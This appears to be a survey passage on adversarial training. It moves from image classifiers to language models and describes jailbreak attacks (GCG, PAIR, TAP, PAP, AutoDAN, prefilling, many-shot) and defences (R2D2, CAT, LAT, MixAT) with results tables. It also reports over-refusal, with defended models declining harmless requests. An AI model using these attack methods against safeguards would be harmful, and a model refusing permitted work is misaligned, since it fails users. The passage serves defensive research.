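
Two approaches from 2025 turn unseen attacks into seen ones. One is continual robust training, in which developers start with a robust network and fine-tune it whenever somebody discovers a new attack. Dai and colleagues (2025) showed in experiments with StAdv how quickly such fine-tuning can work. They also set two limits on the loss under the worst attack known so far. The loss may reach the higher limit for a fixed period after the discovery, but must then stay below the lower one.

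Until developers discover an attack and fine-tune the network against it, the network still needs some resistance to it. The ℓ∞-trained network in the StAdv experiments had little resistance to StAdv before fine-tuning, so an attacker who found StAdv before the developers did could exploit that weakness for as long as the attack remained secret.

To improve both the initial training and the fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues penalize how far an attack can move the network's scores. This distance is closely related to variation, because if no attack can move the scores by more than D, no two attacked versions of the image can have scores more than 2D apart. Their bound for this penalty applies to any two attacks, even when neither attack's set contains the other's.

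They tested the method on two sequences of four attacks, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. They report that the penalty raised union accuracy across ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor attacks by 5.48% compared with the same procedure without it. In further tests on more than 100 combinations of attacks, they also tried replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise, which takes less computation. Noise helped the initial network resist unseen attacks, but only the adversarial version preserved robustness during fine-tuning, improving union accuracy by up to 7.85%.

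*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses a bandit algorithm to divide training among several attacks. The algorithm repeatedly chooses an attack and uses the results to favor those that currently seem most useful, while still trying the others occasionally. Like Croce and Hein's error-based sampling, it can only choose from attacks that developers have already supplied.

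## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get the models to answer anyway. The results of adversarial training against jailbreaks partly match those for image classifiers. The models resist attacks like those used in training but often fail against attacks that work differently.

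### Attacks without a norm

Unlike an attack on an image, a jailbreak does not have to stay close to an original input. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that the attacker may use any text that makes the model produce the harmful reply. A norm would help little in limiting the text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Developers therefore have no natural perturbation set to train on.

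Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, and can use the gradient only to choose which tokens to try. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, adds a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly replaces them to make a harmful reply more likely. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes per prompt to run GCG on a model with seven billion parameters.

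Other attacks produce readable text. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly in response to the target's replies. PAP rephrases the request using persuasion techniques, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful reply. This rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. As with image classifiers that can reject inputs, researchers also need to measure how many harmless requests the model refuses.

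### Training on one attack

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2, which trains only on GCG. To save computation, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them gradually throughout training. Each update goes as follows:

1. Take eight prompts from the pool and run five GCG steps on each, against the current model.
2. Train the model to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
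3. Train it on ordinary conversations as well, so that it stays useful.

For an attacked prompt x′, the loss in the second step is

−log p(refusal | x′) − log(1 − p(harmful reply | x′))

Training took 16 hours on eight A100 chips. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on 400 harmful requests for the trained model and for Zephyr 7B, an ordinary model built from the same base model.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
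|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 resists GCG and AutoPrompt, an older attack that also uses gradients to choose tokens, but it protects much less against PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks, an approach Tramèr and Boneh had tried with images.

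Zephyr was easy to improve on because it complied with about two thirds of these requests without any attack. R2D2 complied with 14.2% without an attack, so part of its gain came from learning to refuse plain requests. The TAP attack still raised R2D2's compliance to 60.8%.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that R2D2 preserved general performance. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without R2D2. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues found a serious problem that MT-Bench had not revealed. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It also answered some harmful requests when they were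 phrased politely. The model had partly learned to recognise the style of the training requests instead of their harmfulness, much as Kurakin's network had learned to infer the label from the attack.

### Training on changes to embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers can change gradually, so Xhonneux and colleagues ran a multi-step gradient attack on them, much as Mądry and colleagues did on pixels. The attack takes ten steps and keeps each token's embedding within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the original. It needs 20 forward and backward passes per example, while R2D2's shortened GCG attack needs 2,570.

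Most altered embeddings do not correspond to any real token, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. Every text attack is therefore an unseen type of perturbation for a model trained on these embeddings.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions of the method. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. CAPO leaves these out and limits how far the model's preference for the refusal moves from the original model's. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which attacks succeeded and the percentage of the 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

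| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |

Robustness to embedding changes carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN. Fine-tuning Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the embedding attacks were responsible for most of the gain. Transfer to PAIR was less reliable. CAT did not help Phi-3-Mini against PAIR, and it lowered PAIR's success rate on Mistral by only 12.5 points.

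CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-Mini, but prompts filled with examples of compliance still succeeded 17.5% of the time. This contradicts the paper's claim of complete robustness to every attack tested.

One-step training seemed to work here. GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests against Gemma trained with a single attack step and 17.5% after ten-step training, a difference of four requests out of 40. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only with GCG, so they could have missed a collapse like those in image classifiers. They checked their main models for gradient masking by removing the limit on the embedding attack, which then broke every model, as expected without gradient masking.

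*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for the transfer from embeddings to text. For a linear transformer, a simplified model, it proves a bound on the error under attacks on the original input. The bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows.

There is also evidence of transfer to longer attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training on added strings of one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. If length is treated as the budget, this transfer is much better than what Mądry and colleagues found on MNIST. The result covers only longer attacks of the same type, not rewritten requests.

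### Training on changes inside the model

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass on as they process a prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues suggested in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) that these activations represent more abstract features than the input does, so attacking them might suppress harmful behaviour more thoroughly. They used PGD to find changes to the activations at four layers that made a harmful reply more likely, and trained the model to refuse despite these changes.

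The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B. The middle column is a control, trained on refusals but without attacks. The last column combines LAT with attacks on embeddings. Training used none of the text attacks in the table.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training only | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
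| Many-shot, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that their automatic grader sometimes counted more false successes than real ones, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They also manually found some prompts that still worked on the LAT-trained model.

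The Llama 3 LAT model answered 99.8% of harmless requests in its developers' own test. *MixAT* (2025) evaluates the released model on XSTest, a harder set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect wrongful refusals. The model answered 63.6% of them, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama 3.

### Mixing text attacks with embedding attacks

MixAT, the method introduced in that paper, rephrases a harmful request with PAP and then changes the embeddings of the rephrased version. If R(x) is the set of rephrasings of a request x, the training examples have the form

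x′ + δ, where x′ is in R(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

By default, half of the training batches use rephrased requests and half use the original wording. A variant called DualAT also uses both kinds of attack, but never on the same prompt, like Tramèr and Boneh's mixtures for images.

The table gives results for Zephyr 7B, in per cent. The "any attack" column shows the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack worked. The attacks include plain requests, TAP and AutoDAN. This measure corresponds to union accuracy, but lower is better.

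| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| PAP only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

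R2D2 and PAP-only training each stop the attack used in training but not the other one. PAP succeeds on 65% of requests against R2D2, which was trained on GCG, and GCG succeeds on 55% against the model trained on PAP. An attacker who can try every attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests against either model.

MixAT does much better, and it completely resisted PAIR, an attack left out of its training. It is weakest against GCG, which was also left out. Adding GCG to a tenth of the training examples lowered GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%, but training time rose from about two hours to sixteen on a single chip, and the model answered fewer harmless requests.

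Combining the two attacks in one prompt worked better than alternating between them. The difference between 22.5% and 15.0% is only three harmful requests out of 40, but MixAT also answered many more of the 250 XSTest requests than DualAT did. Both differences were in the same direction on Llama 3.

The attacks also had to keep up with the model. When training used attacks computed in advance on the original model, the "any attack" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. (The paper's main table gives 15.0% for MixAT on Zephyr, a difference of one request.)

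*MixAT* claims the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but wrongful refusals make this doubtful for some models. On Llama 3, MixAT had a lower "any attack" rate than the released LAT model (25.0% versus 40.0%), but it also answered fewer XSTest requests (40.0% versus 63.6%). On Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, MixAT reduced the "any attack" rate from 100% to 7.5%, but it also reduced the share of XSTest requests answered from 98.8% to 47.2%.

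Training an image network on more types of change usually makes it less resistant to each one. In these language models, the same refusal works against every attack, so resisting one need not conflict with resisting another. The main difficulty is telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

### Later tests

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 48.0% in *HarmBench*, 60.0% in Xhonneux and colleagues' paper, and 7.5% in *MixAT*. The last two figures are based on only 40 requests each, but the gap between them is too large for chance alone to explain. Differences in how the researchers ran the attack or judged the replies probably contributed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, found that even the ranking of models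 depends on the measure of success.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *MixAT* reports that when ten replies were sampled for each harmful prompt, a higher temperature barely changed the attack's average success rate but made it more likely that at least one of the ten replies was harmful.

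The comparisons of R2D2, CAT, LAT and MixAT used standard attacks that were not designed around the weaknesses of a particular defence. An attacker who studied one of these models might break it more reliably, as often happened with image defences.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and almost completely stopped those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt in response to the model's replies. Newer versions were not always more robust. The comparison does not show how much of the models' resistance comes from adversarial training.

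*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, found that attacks spread over several messages were among the most effective and worked across many models. It attributed this to safety training data that consists mainly of short, single exchanges. R2D2, CAT and MixAT also train on single requests, so an attack that builds up over a conversation is unlike anything in their training.
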